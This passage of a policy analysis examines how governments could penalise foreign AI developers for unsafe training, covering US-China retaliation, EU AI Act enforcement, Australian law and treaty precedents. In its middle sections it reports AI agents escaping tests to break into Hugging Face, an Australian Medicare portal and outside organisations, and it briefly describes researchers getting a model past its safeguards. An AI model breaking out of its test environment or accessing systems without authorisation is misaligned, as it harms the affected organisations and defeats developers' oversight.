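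This is strong evidence that retaliation can deter the penalising state. Expected retaliation counts against imposing a penalty in the inequality for the government's decision, and the rare-earth controls of October 2025 had just given Washington a good reason to raise its estimate of that retaliation. The committee believed the legal conditions for listing DeepSeek were already met, and Beijing did not have to make a new threat about DeepSeek in particular.

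The secrecy weakened deterrence further, because DeepSeek could hardly adjust its behaviour in response to a decision nobody had announced. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said the pause was probably also letting American technology reach adversaries.

Fear of retaliation may not be the whole explanation, since the administration also wanted a trade deal for its own sake. Nor did it stop every American measure. The Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies that same June, and in November Commerce restricted rented chips just before a meeting between the two presidents. When Commerce resumed adding companies to the Entity List on 23 November, it still left out DeepSeek and CXMT. China's leverage seems to have delayed American penalties and diverted them from some prominent targets, but not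 ended them.

### A company caught between two laws

Retaliation also affects companies that are not part of the dispute. The United States had imposed blocking sanctions on five Chinese refineries that it accused of buying Iranian oil, and on 28 April 2026 the Treasury warned that banks helping them could face sanctions too. Four days later China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) issued its first order under the 2021 blocking rules. The order forbade everyone in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, to comply with the sanctions on the refineries.

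Suppose the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese laboratory for skipping safety tests, and MOFCOM responded with the same kind of order. A British bank with branches in Shanghai and New York would have several options, none of them comfortable:

- Drop the laboratory. The Shanghai branch could then face a warning, an order to correct its conduct or a fine, and the rules set no amount for the fine. The laboratory could also sue.
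- Keep serving it and risk American sanctions. The bank could make payments in yuan, which US officials find harder to see, according to Fortune (2026), but hiding the business would not make it legal in America.
- Ask one government to relent. MOFCOM can grant an exemption if obeying its order would cause exceptional hardship, and Squire Patton Boggs (2026) suggest applying to the US Treasury for a licence as the alternative.
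- Leave one of the two countries, if the business there is small enough to lose.

The bank would probably obey whichever country could hurt it more. For a large international bank, that is usually the United States, because the bank needs dollars. A small Chinese lender with no American business would lose little by obeying Beijing.

Chinese courts are making the first option more expensive. When a Singaporean shipping company refused to deliver a cargo because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese sender, the Shanghai Maritime Court ordered it to pay compensation, even though Singaporean law governed the contract, according to CMS. In a pending case, a Chinese energy company is suing the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million. The banks never completed the company's payment to a Hong Kong oil trader, which the United States later sanctioned over alleged links to Iran.

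A blocking order is much less useful to a laboratory that needs chips, because it can't make a supplier in Taiwan or California ship them, though it can stop a bank in Shanghai from closing an account. Debevoise notes that Decree 835 might reach people outside China, but it is unclear how Beijing would enforce it there. China's blocking rules therefore protect better against financial sanctions than against export controls, which matter more to the leading Chinese developers.

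### The European versions

The European Union adopted its Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, in 1996 in response to American penalties on foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran or Libya. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the US laws listed in its annex. Companies can sue to recover losses those laws cause them, and European courts will not enforce American judgments based on those laws. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if it would otherwise suffer serious damage.

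The statute's record is poor. The EU updated it in August 2018, after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran, so that European companies could keep trading there. The French oil company Total abandoned a large Iranian gas project that same month. Many other European companies left too, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one and European governments rarely punished them for leaving.

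A 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice shows how difficult enforcement can be. Telekom Deutschland, a German telephone company whose parent group made about half its revenue in the United States, had ended its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions. The court held that a company may end a contract without giving a reason, but that it must prove it had another motive if the evidence suggests it was obeying the sanctions. Judges must also consider whether forcing the company to continue the contract would cause it disproportionate losses, so a company with much to lose in America may have a defence.

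The statute would cover US penalties on a European AI developer only if the EU first added the American law to the annex. The EU might prefer a newer tool, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (Regulation 2023/2675), which took effect in December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy.

The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place, so one government cannot veto the finding. If talks with the other country fail, the Commission can respond with tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on intellectual property, though the whole process could easily take longer than a training run.

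A penalty's design would affect whether the instrument applies. If Washington cut off a French laboratory until it ran certain tests, the pressure would be on a company, and France could struggle to argue that a government was being coerced. Senator Sanders's data-centre bill would be an easier case, because withholding chips from countries without comparable laws is an attempt to change another government's policy through trade.

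### Is retaliation automatic?

Beijing objects to nearly every American penalty, but what it does next varies a great deal.

| Date | What prompted it | Beijing's response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | US chip controls | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | In kind; suspended in November 2025 |
| October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Controls on rare earths, including some foreign-made goods | In kind; suspended within a month as part of a bargain |
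| May 2026 | Sanctions on five refineries | Order forbidding compliance | Blocking order |
| 22 June 2026 | Pentagon listing of Alibaba, Baidu and others | Dual-use export ban on 10 US companies; procurement ban on 46 | In kind |
| 27 July 2026 | Threat of sanctions over distillation | Warning | Words |
| 5 August 2026 | US bans on imports from 43 Chinese companies and on new robots | Sanctions on seven US entities; tighter drone exports | In kind |
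| October 2026 | Trade-secret sanctions on five AI-related companies | Warning, then draft rules on trade secrets | Words and a new legal power |
| November 2026 | Limits on rented chips | Warning | Words so far |

Even when Beijing retaliates in kind, it can choose targets that limit the harm to China, as it did in June. NPR's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (2026) reports that MOFCOM called the June measures a response to the Pentagon's list. The measures forbade people in third countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies, but most of these companies were in defence, where the two countries hardly traded anyway, or were trying to mine rare earths outside China. Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that the measures left American consumer-technology and biotech companies alone,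 and suggests that Beijing wanted to avoid a serious escalation.

The August measures were broader but still closely matched American actions. McCarthy's *China hits US with sanctions, drone export curbs ahead of Xi visit* (2026) reports that MOFCOM tied six of its seven listings to the import ban and the seventh to the ban on robots. MOFCOM also opened a security investigation into imported office equipment and suspended some cooperation on factory inspections. China matched Europe's action almost exactly in July, when it put 14 EU entities on its export control list after the EU had listed 14 Chinese ones, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026).

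China has so far answered American threats only with threats of its own. On 27 July, after US officials had talked of sanctioning Moonshot, MOFCOM accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and double standards, claiming that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests. It also cited nearly 200 American start-ups that wanted to keep their access to Chinese open models, to remind Washington that sanctions would have opponents at home. The United States has not sanctioned Moonshot, but outsiders cannot tell whether the warning had anything to do with that.

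Of the AI penalties Washington has actually imposed, the trade-secret sanctions of 19 October come closest to a test of how China would retaliate. Beijing promised "necessary measures" the next day without saying what they were. On 26 October China's commerce ministry published draft rules that would let it ban foreigners who steal Chinese trade secrets from trading with China, investing there or entering the country. Steptoe points out that the ministry could act on a "real threat" to China's interests before any harm occurred. The ministry could also lift the measures if the offender stopped or paid compensation.

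Officials are unlikely to have written the draft in a week, and Steptoe place it within a year-long effort to keep valuable technology in China. Still, its timing makes it look like retaliation, and it resembles the American law in several respects. The draft penalised nobody. Beijing may have held back because the five companies mattered little to its AI industry. If so, sanctions on DeepSeek or Moonshot could bring a much harsher response.

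The limits on rented chips came next, and they threaten the leading developers directly. On 17 November MOFCOM said it would take counter-measures if Washington persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later, and a day after the US Commerce Department had blacklisted Alibaba's subsidiary, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its mineral ban. This suggests that retaliation is not automatic, since letting the suspension lapse would have been an obvious response. But Beijing may only have postponed its answer, because it was still negotiating over the trade truce and Xi expected to see Trump again in December. It had also taken two weeks to respond to the Pentagon's list in June.

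China also has a reason to limit its use of mineral bans, its strongest means of retaliation. Each ban encourages customers to develop other sources, and the US government is already urging its partners to do that. American chip controls likewise encourage customers to develop other sources.

Washington still cannot discount the threat of retaliation, because the mild responses of late 2026 may partly reflect its choice of targets. Counting only the penalties it imposed leaves out those it abandoned because it expected too strong a response, just as counting imposed sanctions leaves out the countries that never started a weapons programme. The DeepSeek listing is one abandoned penalty, and there may be others that have not leaked.

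Most other governments have far less leverage. A small country whose laboratory depends on American chips could pass a blocking statute, but without something like China's minerals or the EU's market, it would struggle to make either the US government or its own companies take the law seriously.

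## What happens when the foreign developer is American?

For most governments, the leading foreign developers are American. If OpenAI, Anthropic or Google skipped its safety tests, the EU, Britain, Australia and China would be in the position of country B. Australia mines lithium and rare earths, but only China dominates the supply of minerals that American factories need. American laboratories run on American-designed chips and do most of their business at home. Europe has the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but most of those machines are in Asian factories that supply the whole world. A ban on selling new ones would be slow to hurt an American laboratory and would hurt everyone else too.

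The EU, Britain and Australia can influence American developers mainly by offering or withholding access to their customers. The penalties in this section are therefore mainly for breaking market rules, and they affect unsafe training only indirectly.

### Whom the EU's AI Act covers

The European Union has gone furthest in using access to its customers as a lasting source of power over foreign developers. Article 2 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that people use in the EU. Because the duties are tied to market access, the EU mostly avoids the argument over whether a state may regulate what foreigners do at home.

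All providers of such models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, have further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

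ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, also describes testing by outside experts as a duty for very capable models. The laboratory in country A would therefore have a problem if it sold its untested model in Europe. It would also have to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a planned model would pass the threshold, which can be before training finishes.

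But all this assumes that the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's preamble adds that the duties should not apply when a developer uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. An American company could train a very dangerous model in Texas and use it for AI research inside the company without any obligation to the Commission. It could also sell an older model in the EU while withholding its newest one, much as Meta withheld a new model from the EU in 2024 because it found the rules unpredictable.

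### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). It can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly can be fined up to the same amount.

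The AI Office has also gained 38 staff and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The channel may matter more than the extra staff, because proving a breach depends so much on insiders.

A hypothetical American developer with a turnover of $40 billion a year could be fined at most 3% of that, or $1.2 billion. Suppose a fifth of its sales are in the EU and it would lose 40 cents of profit for every dollar of sales it gave up there. Leaving the EU would then cost it $3.2 billion a year, so it would rather pay the largest possible fine than leave.

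Unfortunately, if skipping the tests is worth $2 billion, as in the earlier example, the developer would also rather pay the fine than run them, even if it is certain to be caught and the Commission is certain to impose the maximum.

Exclusion from the market is a better threat. Two years of it would cost the developer $6.4 billion, which is enough to deter if the combined chance of detection and enforcement is above about 31%. A one-year exclusion would deter only if that chance were above about 63%. But the developer can probably end its exclusion by running the tests late. If the tests take three months, it loses about $0.8 billion in Europe and keeps whatever lead it gained by skipping them.

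A developer with only 5% of its sales in the EU might leave if it expected large fines every year, because leaving would lose it just $0.8 billion a year. The EU could then have difficulty collecting an old fine, since American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties.

### The first requests

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that in late August the Commission used its new powers for the first time. It asked leading developers how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies received the safety questions and about 20 others received questions on copyright and training data. She confirmed that the questions went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies,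 and that the Commission had enclosed guidance on carrying out an outside evaluation.

These are binding requests but only a preliminary step, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

The questions became more pointed after the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the two companies volunteered documents but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, the AI Office wants to know how many incidents there were, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what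 the companies changed afterwards.

Virkkunen said that both companies had been reporting incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and still lacked a full picture. She suspects the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

On 9 November, Virkkunen said the Commission was still analysing the first answers and that opening an investigation was one possible next step, although several newspapers have already called this an investigation. She announced no fine and no restriction on any model. Three months is not long for a regulator, but by the estimates in Gan's model, a rival can close a good part of the gap to the frontier in that time.

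### Does an escaped model count?

The Commission may not have authority over these cases. Both companies were testing models when the agents got out, and lawyers Constantin cites think the research exemption covers testing.

A Commission official gave a different reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules to the test itself, but it will apply them if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, evidently don't think the text supports that reading. According to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, they said the law does not apply to research, development or testing, and called on Parliament and the member states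 to close the gap.

The critics seem to have the easier argument on the wording, since a model that breaks out of a test has not obviously been placed on any market. But the Commission can point to the preamble, which limits the exemption for internal use to cases where people's rights are unaffected. The dispute could reach the EU's Court of Justice.

Even if the Commission wins, the Act will cover unsafe training only after an incident in Europe. This is the incident trigger discussed earlier, and it has the same drawbacks. A developer that trained recklessly but happened to avoid an incident there would have broken no European rule.

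### How Washington responds to European digital rules

The US government objected to European digital law long before the AI Office could fine anyone. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burden American companies. In August he threatened such countries with extra tariffs and with limits on exports of American technology and chips.

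The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business that September, reportedly after delaying the decision a few days because of the trade talks. Trump threatened a trade investigation under Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to foreign practices the United States considers unfair. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million. The US Trade Representative then named European companies that could face fees or restrictions in America, including the software company SAP and the AI developer Mistral. A week later the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation.

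These measures show the kind of response a European official would have to expect for fining an American laboratory, although none of them was a response to an AI safety rule. The visa bans were a new kind of measure because they targeted people instead of trade.

Europe kept enforcing its rules afterwards. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok. In July it fined Google another €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 2 December it questioned Google, Apple and Meta about apps that produce fake nude images, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* reports.

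Enforcement may still have become milder. The July fine was well under 1% of the yearly turnover of Google's parent company, while the law allows up to 10%. Nobody outside the Commission can count the cases it decided not to open, and the same problem arises with the Chinese companies that Washington never listed.

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and later. European companies had lobbied for a delay too, so American pressure can't fully explain it. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to OpenAI and Anthropic, took effect on schedule.

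The US government might react somewhat differently to a fine for unsafe training than it did to earlier fines. It has itself forced an American company to pull a model over weak safeguards, so it would find it awkward to call a European safety rule a pretext. It might still object that the decision should be its own. The EU could answer American threats with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, but that would take months and would invite the restrictions on chips that Trump has already mentioned.

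### Australia hears about it in September

Australia had a more direct grievance than the EU did. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September.

Australia had no law on frontier AI to apply. In December 2025 its government had chosen to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a general AI act. Three of those could in principle cover an intrusion of this kind, though each fits poorly:

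- The Criminal Code punishes unauthorised access to restricted data with up to two years in prison, and covers acts abroad that have results in Australia. But prosecutors must prove that somebody intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. An agent that acts against its developer's wishes leaves them without an obvious culprit.
- Under the Privacy Act a company can pay A$50 million, three times the benefit it gained or 30% of its turnover during the breach, whichever is greatest. This is a much higher ceiling than Europe's. It applies only to serious misuse of personal information, so it would depend on what the agent took.
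- Australia can freeze the assets of people involved in a significant cyber incident and bar them from the country. It first used this power in January 2024, against a Russian it held responsible for stealing the records of a private health insurer.

The last of these is a fully unilateral penalty. Australia could lawfully use it to create a serious problem for OpenAI's managers, but it is hard to imagine a close American ally treating them like a Russian hacker over an accident.

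None of the three would have given OpenAI advance guidance on how to contain its agents, either. They penalise an intrusion or a leak, whatever precautions the developer took. The delay until September was a separate weakness. Australian law requires an organisation to report a serious breach of the personal data it holds, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. Europe's duty to report serious incidents falls on the developer, so it would have been more useful here, provided it applies to a model under test.

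### Britain asks, China is already shut out

Britain has no frontier AI law either, and its draft superintelligence bill would not cover training abroad. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) wrote *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* when the government was preparing a narrower bill. The paper reports on a meeting of experts about how such a law could influence foreign companies. Caputo and colleagues hoped for a "London Effect", in which foreign developers adopt British practices because the rules are clear and workable. They also proposed a backstop for systems that could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom, so that a minister could act in an emergency without claiming to regulate AI worldwide.

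That backstop would be closer to a rule against unsafe training abroad than anything in the EU's Act, because it doesn't depend on a sale. But Caputo and colleagues advise Britain not to stretch its authority too far, and to accept foreign regulators' assurances where it can trust them.

So far Britain has done quite well by asking developers for access. In May 2026 its AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had been able to test Anthropic's Mythos model directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. The EU's cybersecurity agency could test the model only after months of talks, Boursorama reports, and an anonymous European official expects this to happen again.

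The comparison is a little unfair, because the Commission could not yet enforce the Act in May, and Washington had tightly restricted distribution of Mythos abroad. Still, it suggests that a regulator can learn things through technical skill and a friendly relationship that it could not learn by threatening a large fine. But a voluntary arrangement lasts only as long as the company, and increasingly the US government, wants it to.

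China, by contrast, has plenty of leverage over the United States through rare earths, but almost none over American developers as sellers. OpenAI and Anthropic already refuse to serve China, so it can't threaten to expel them. A Chinese penalty for unsafe training in California would have to hurt American factories instead, and it would affect the developer only if the US government passed the pressure on.

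### An order in Washington, a shutdown everywhere

On 12 June 2026, European governments saw how much they depend on American AI. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that day to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could not tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

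Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Officials had used them for chips, but had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet clearly counts as an export.

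The dispute was about safeguards. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its protections. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other companies' models could find them too.

The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) it also promised the government early access to future models, faster warnings about weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

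This is the clearest case so far of a government getting a frontier developer to change its safeguards under pressure, and it took 18 days. However, it was not a penalty on a foreign developer, and it concerned a released model rather than a training run. The US government could do this because it controlled the company's access to nearly everybody else. It acted without a published standard, so another developer could not have learned from the order how to avoid the next one. The settlement covered only these two models, and the threat to later ones remains, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

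Customers abroad had done nothing wrong and had no say. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government over its Canadian teams' loss of access. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying it is "never a good idea to have one option".

### Can a dependent customer make threats?

Optimists about European power argue that a company that must meet strict rules in a large market will often meet them everywhere, because running two versions is expensive. The argument is unusually strong for AI training. Google can show Europeans different search results, as it began to do after the July fine, and change nothing elsewhere. But a developer can't train the same model safely for Europe and unsafely for everyone else. If it wants to sell the model in the EU, the tests it runs to meet EU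 rules also protect Americans.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. This is some evidence that they would rather adapt than leave the EU market. It is weaker evidence of how they would respond to burdensome rules, because both were already doing much of what the code requires.

Sceptics reply that the Commission could hardly carry out its strongest threat. If it ordered a leading American model off the market, European companies that had built products on it would suffer at once, much as Legion did, while the developer would keep its American customers. The developer knows this, so it will assign q a low value. Leicht, an AI specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Axios that no country, China included, is close enough to the United States in data centres or chip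 production to make the Trump administration reconsider. And if the US government sided with the developer, it could cut Europe off from other models as quickly as it did in June.

The sceptics are right about the extreme case, but American developers also depend on European customers. The hypothetical developer above earns $3.2 billion a year in Europe, and Anthropic was clearly anxious to get its foreign customers back. For an American company, keeping the European market is well worth meeting a demand that costs a few hundred million dollars, such as an outside evaluation before release, but it is not worth abandoning a training run that might put the company ahead of its rivals. For demands between these two, much depends on whether the US government objects, since a developer can easily risk annoying the EU if its own government will defend it.

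Governments can also make themselves less dependent on American models. Leicht thinks Chinese models, especially those that users can download and run themselves, will be an attractive back-up for some purposes. A European bank with a Chinese model in reserve would lose less if the Commission banned an American one. But the Commission would then be relying on developers it knows even less about.

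Virkkunen would prefer Europe to build its own leading models, so that it depends on neither the United States nor China. That would make it easier for the EU to ban an unsafe American model. It would also add another developer to the race, backed by a government that badly wanted it to catch up.

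## Do such threats help or harm negotiation of international AI rules?

A penalty can affect what a laboratory's government is willing to sign even if it doesn't change how the laboratory trains AI. Most people who propose penalties also want a treaty. Sanders and Casar, ControlAI and the MIRI researchers all treat international rules as the goal, so a penalty that prevented a treaty would do more harm than good to their aims, even if it made one laboratory more careful.

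### Leverage and provocation

Suppose country B wants country A to sign a rule that requires outside tests before any large training run. According to the leverage argument, B's penalty puts pressure on A to sign, because A's laboratories lose chips or customers for as long as A stays out. The penalty also protects countries that have already signed. Without it, their companies would lose business to competitors that skip the tests, and their governments would be tempted to leave. B can also offer to lift the penalty on the day A signs, which gives A's leaders a concession to take home.

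According to the provocation argument, the same penalty makes a treaty harder to reach. A's government already suspects that B wants to hold it back, and withholding chips seems to confirm this. Officials in A who favoured a deal now look naive, and those who wanted self-sufficiency get the funding. A then cuts off contact between the two countries' testers and engineers, partly to punish B and partly because the contact now looks like a security risk. Without that contact, nobody works out how inspectors could check a training run, so even a friendlier government in A would later have no workable treaty to sign.

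A's suspicion would be reasonable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum analyse the view that a country should race to AGI, meaning AI that at least matches the most competent people in every field. They point out that a country following this view would prioritise leaving its own developers unrestrained and slowing down its competitors. A penalty on a foreign laboratory fits the second priority. A can tell whether the penalty is a safety measure or a move in the race mainly by checking whether B is also restraining its own developers.

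Their paper includes a simple payoff table for two countries that each choose whether to race or hold back:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

In the table, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this view to people who favour racing, then dispute it, and they attach little importance to the exact numbers. The table still helps show what a penalty would do if the view were right.

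If a penalty takes 1.5 off the payoff of any country that races, racing alone brings only 2.5, which is less than each country gets when both hold back. Neither then wants to break away from joint restraint. But if both are racing, neither wants to stop alone, because racing still brings 0.5, compared with 0 for stopping. The penalty makes a deal possible, but the two countries still need to negotiate it.

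Suppose that B penalises A for racing, but nobody penalises B. B still prefers to race whatever A does. A can see this, so it races too and accepts the penalty. If B raises the penalty above 2, A holds back, but B keeps racing and gets a payoff of 4. A feared this outcome from the start, so it has good reason to resist a negotiation that would lead to it.

### Airlines and the European carbon market

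The European Union's attempt to charge foreign airlines for their carbon emissions gave it leverage in negotiations but also provoked other countries. From January 2012, airlines needed permits for the emissions of every flight that used a European airport, including the part of the journey outside Europe. They received most of the permits free, and faced a fine of €100 for each tonne they failed to cover. The EU acted unilaterally after years of fruitless talks at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation body. It was willing to exempt flights arriving from countries that took equivalent measures.

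The EU's Court of Justice upheld the scheme in December 2011, but opposition continued. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and Airbus complained that Beijing was holding up aircraft orders. More than 20 governments, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow and listed possible counter-measures. The US Congress passed a law that let the transport secretary forbid American airlines to comply. By the time President Obama signed it in late November, the European Commission had already proposed to suspend the scheme for flights to and from other continents.

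The Commission said it was giving ICAO time to agree on a worldwide scheme. ICAO's members decided in 2013 to develop one, and adopted CORSIA in 2016. CORSIA requires airlines to buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere, but only to offset growth in international emissions above a baseline. Until 2027, countries could choose whether to take part. The EU has continued to charge airlines for flights within Europe.

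ICAO had been discussing the problem since the 1990s, so the European measure probably sped up agreement. The EU had also only suspended its scheme, so it could threaten to restore it if the talks failed. But it got a much weaker rule than the one it had tried to impose, and it had to give up most of its penalty before the other countries would agree.

### Bank accounts and turtles

The American tax law FATCA was just as unilateral and far more successful. Congress passed it in 2010 to find money that Americans were hiding abroad. Foreign banks must report accounts held by US taxpayers or lose 30% of certain payments they receive from the United States, such as interest and dividends.

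Many banks could not comply without breaking their own countries' privacy laws. Their governments might have responded with blocking statutes, but in 2012 France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain agreed with Washington that banks would report to their own tax authority, which would pass the information on. More than 100 countries and territories eventually made similar arrangements. In 2013 the same five governments announced that they would exchange such data with each other, and in 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published an international standard for doing so. The first exchanges under it took place in 2017.

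This is the best example for the leverage argument, but the governments that gave way had tax evaders of their own and wanted the same information about them. An AI penalty would work similarly only if A's government already wanted its laboratories to run the tests. The United States also never joined the OECD standard and gives most of its partners less information than it receives. Foreign treasuries tolerated this, but an army that feared losing an AI race might not accept such unequal terms.

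The shrimp dispute is an example of a government penalising first and negotiating later. American shrimp boats had to fit their nets with trapdoors that let sea turtles escape. In 1989 Congress unilaterally banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that harm turtles, unless the US government certified the exporting country. Officials at first applied the ban only around the Caribbean and western Atlantic, where countries had three years to adapt. Then an American court ordered them to enforce it worldwide from May 1996, which gave Asian exporters about four months.

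India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization about the American import ban. In October 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted that protecting turtles could justify such a ban, but it ruled against the United States because of how it had applied this one. American officials had demanded essentially the same programme everywhere, whatever the local conditions, and had denied certificates without giving reasons. They had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but made no serious attempt to reach one with the four complainants.

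The United States kept the ban and corrected these faults. New guidelines in 1999 accepted any programme comparable in effect, and American officials offered technical help. They also joined talks with countries around the Indian Ocean, which led to a non-binding agreement on turtle conservation in 2001. Malaysia brought a second complaint in 2000 and lost in 2001.

So a country can impose a penalty while negotiating, and the ruling is a fairly good guide to how. But the United States opened serious talks only after losing a case, and today it could stall such a ruling by appealing.

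### The ozone treaty

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their use of CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. Under Article 4, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, and restrictions on some products containing CFCs followed. Non-members that could show they met the limits were exempt. Members agreed on these penalties by treaty, so the penalties were not unilateral. However, there was also a unilateral threat, because members of the US Congress had proposed import restrictions on countries that refused to act.

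The Montreal Protocol's limits on trade with non-members removed one of the main attractions of staying out, the chance to take over the CFC business that members were giving up. But members also offered rewards. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. The fund was to receive $160 million over its first three years, or up to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state has now joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade limits much of the credit in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), though it helped that chemical companies were finding substitutes for CFCs.

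The four cases only partly support the idea that a government must restrain its own companies first. Europe made its own airlines buy permits too, but still faced retaliation. The United States offered very little reciprocity over bank accounts and still got its way. The other side's ability to retaliate seems to have mattered more. China could cancel aircraft orders, but a European bank could hardly do without American securities.

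Technical work continued during all of these disputes, which counts against the last step of the provocation argument. Aviation experts kept meeting at ICAO while their governments threatened each other. But ICAO had existed since the 1940s, and the experts who would have to develop checks on AI training have no comparable organisation in which to meet. Their subject is also much closer to military secrets than airline emissions are.

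### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how a penalty on outsiders can hold an agreement together. Each country pays for its own emission cuts, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide and one region suffers a tenth of it. If that region considered only its own interests, it would spend at most $2.50 to avoid emitting the tonne.

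In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however clean the goods are. He divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, with tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club held together at any of these prices. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region, and at $50 a tariff of about 5% did the same. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

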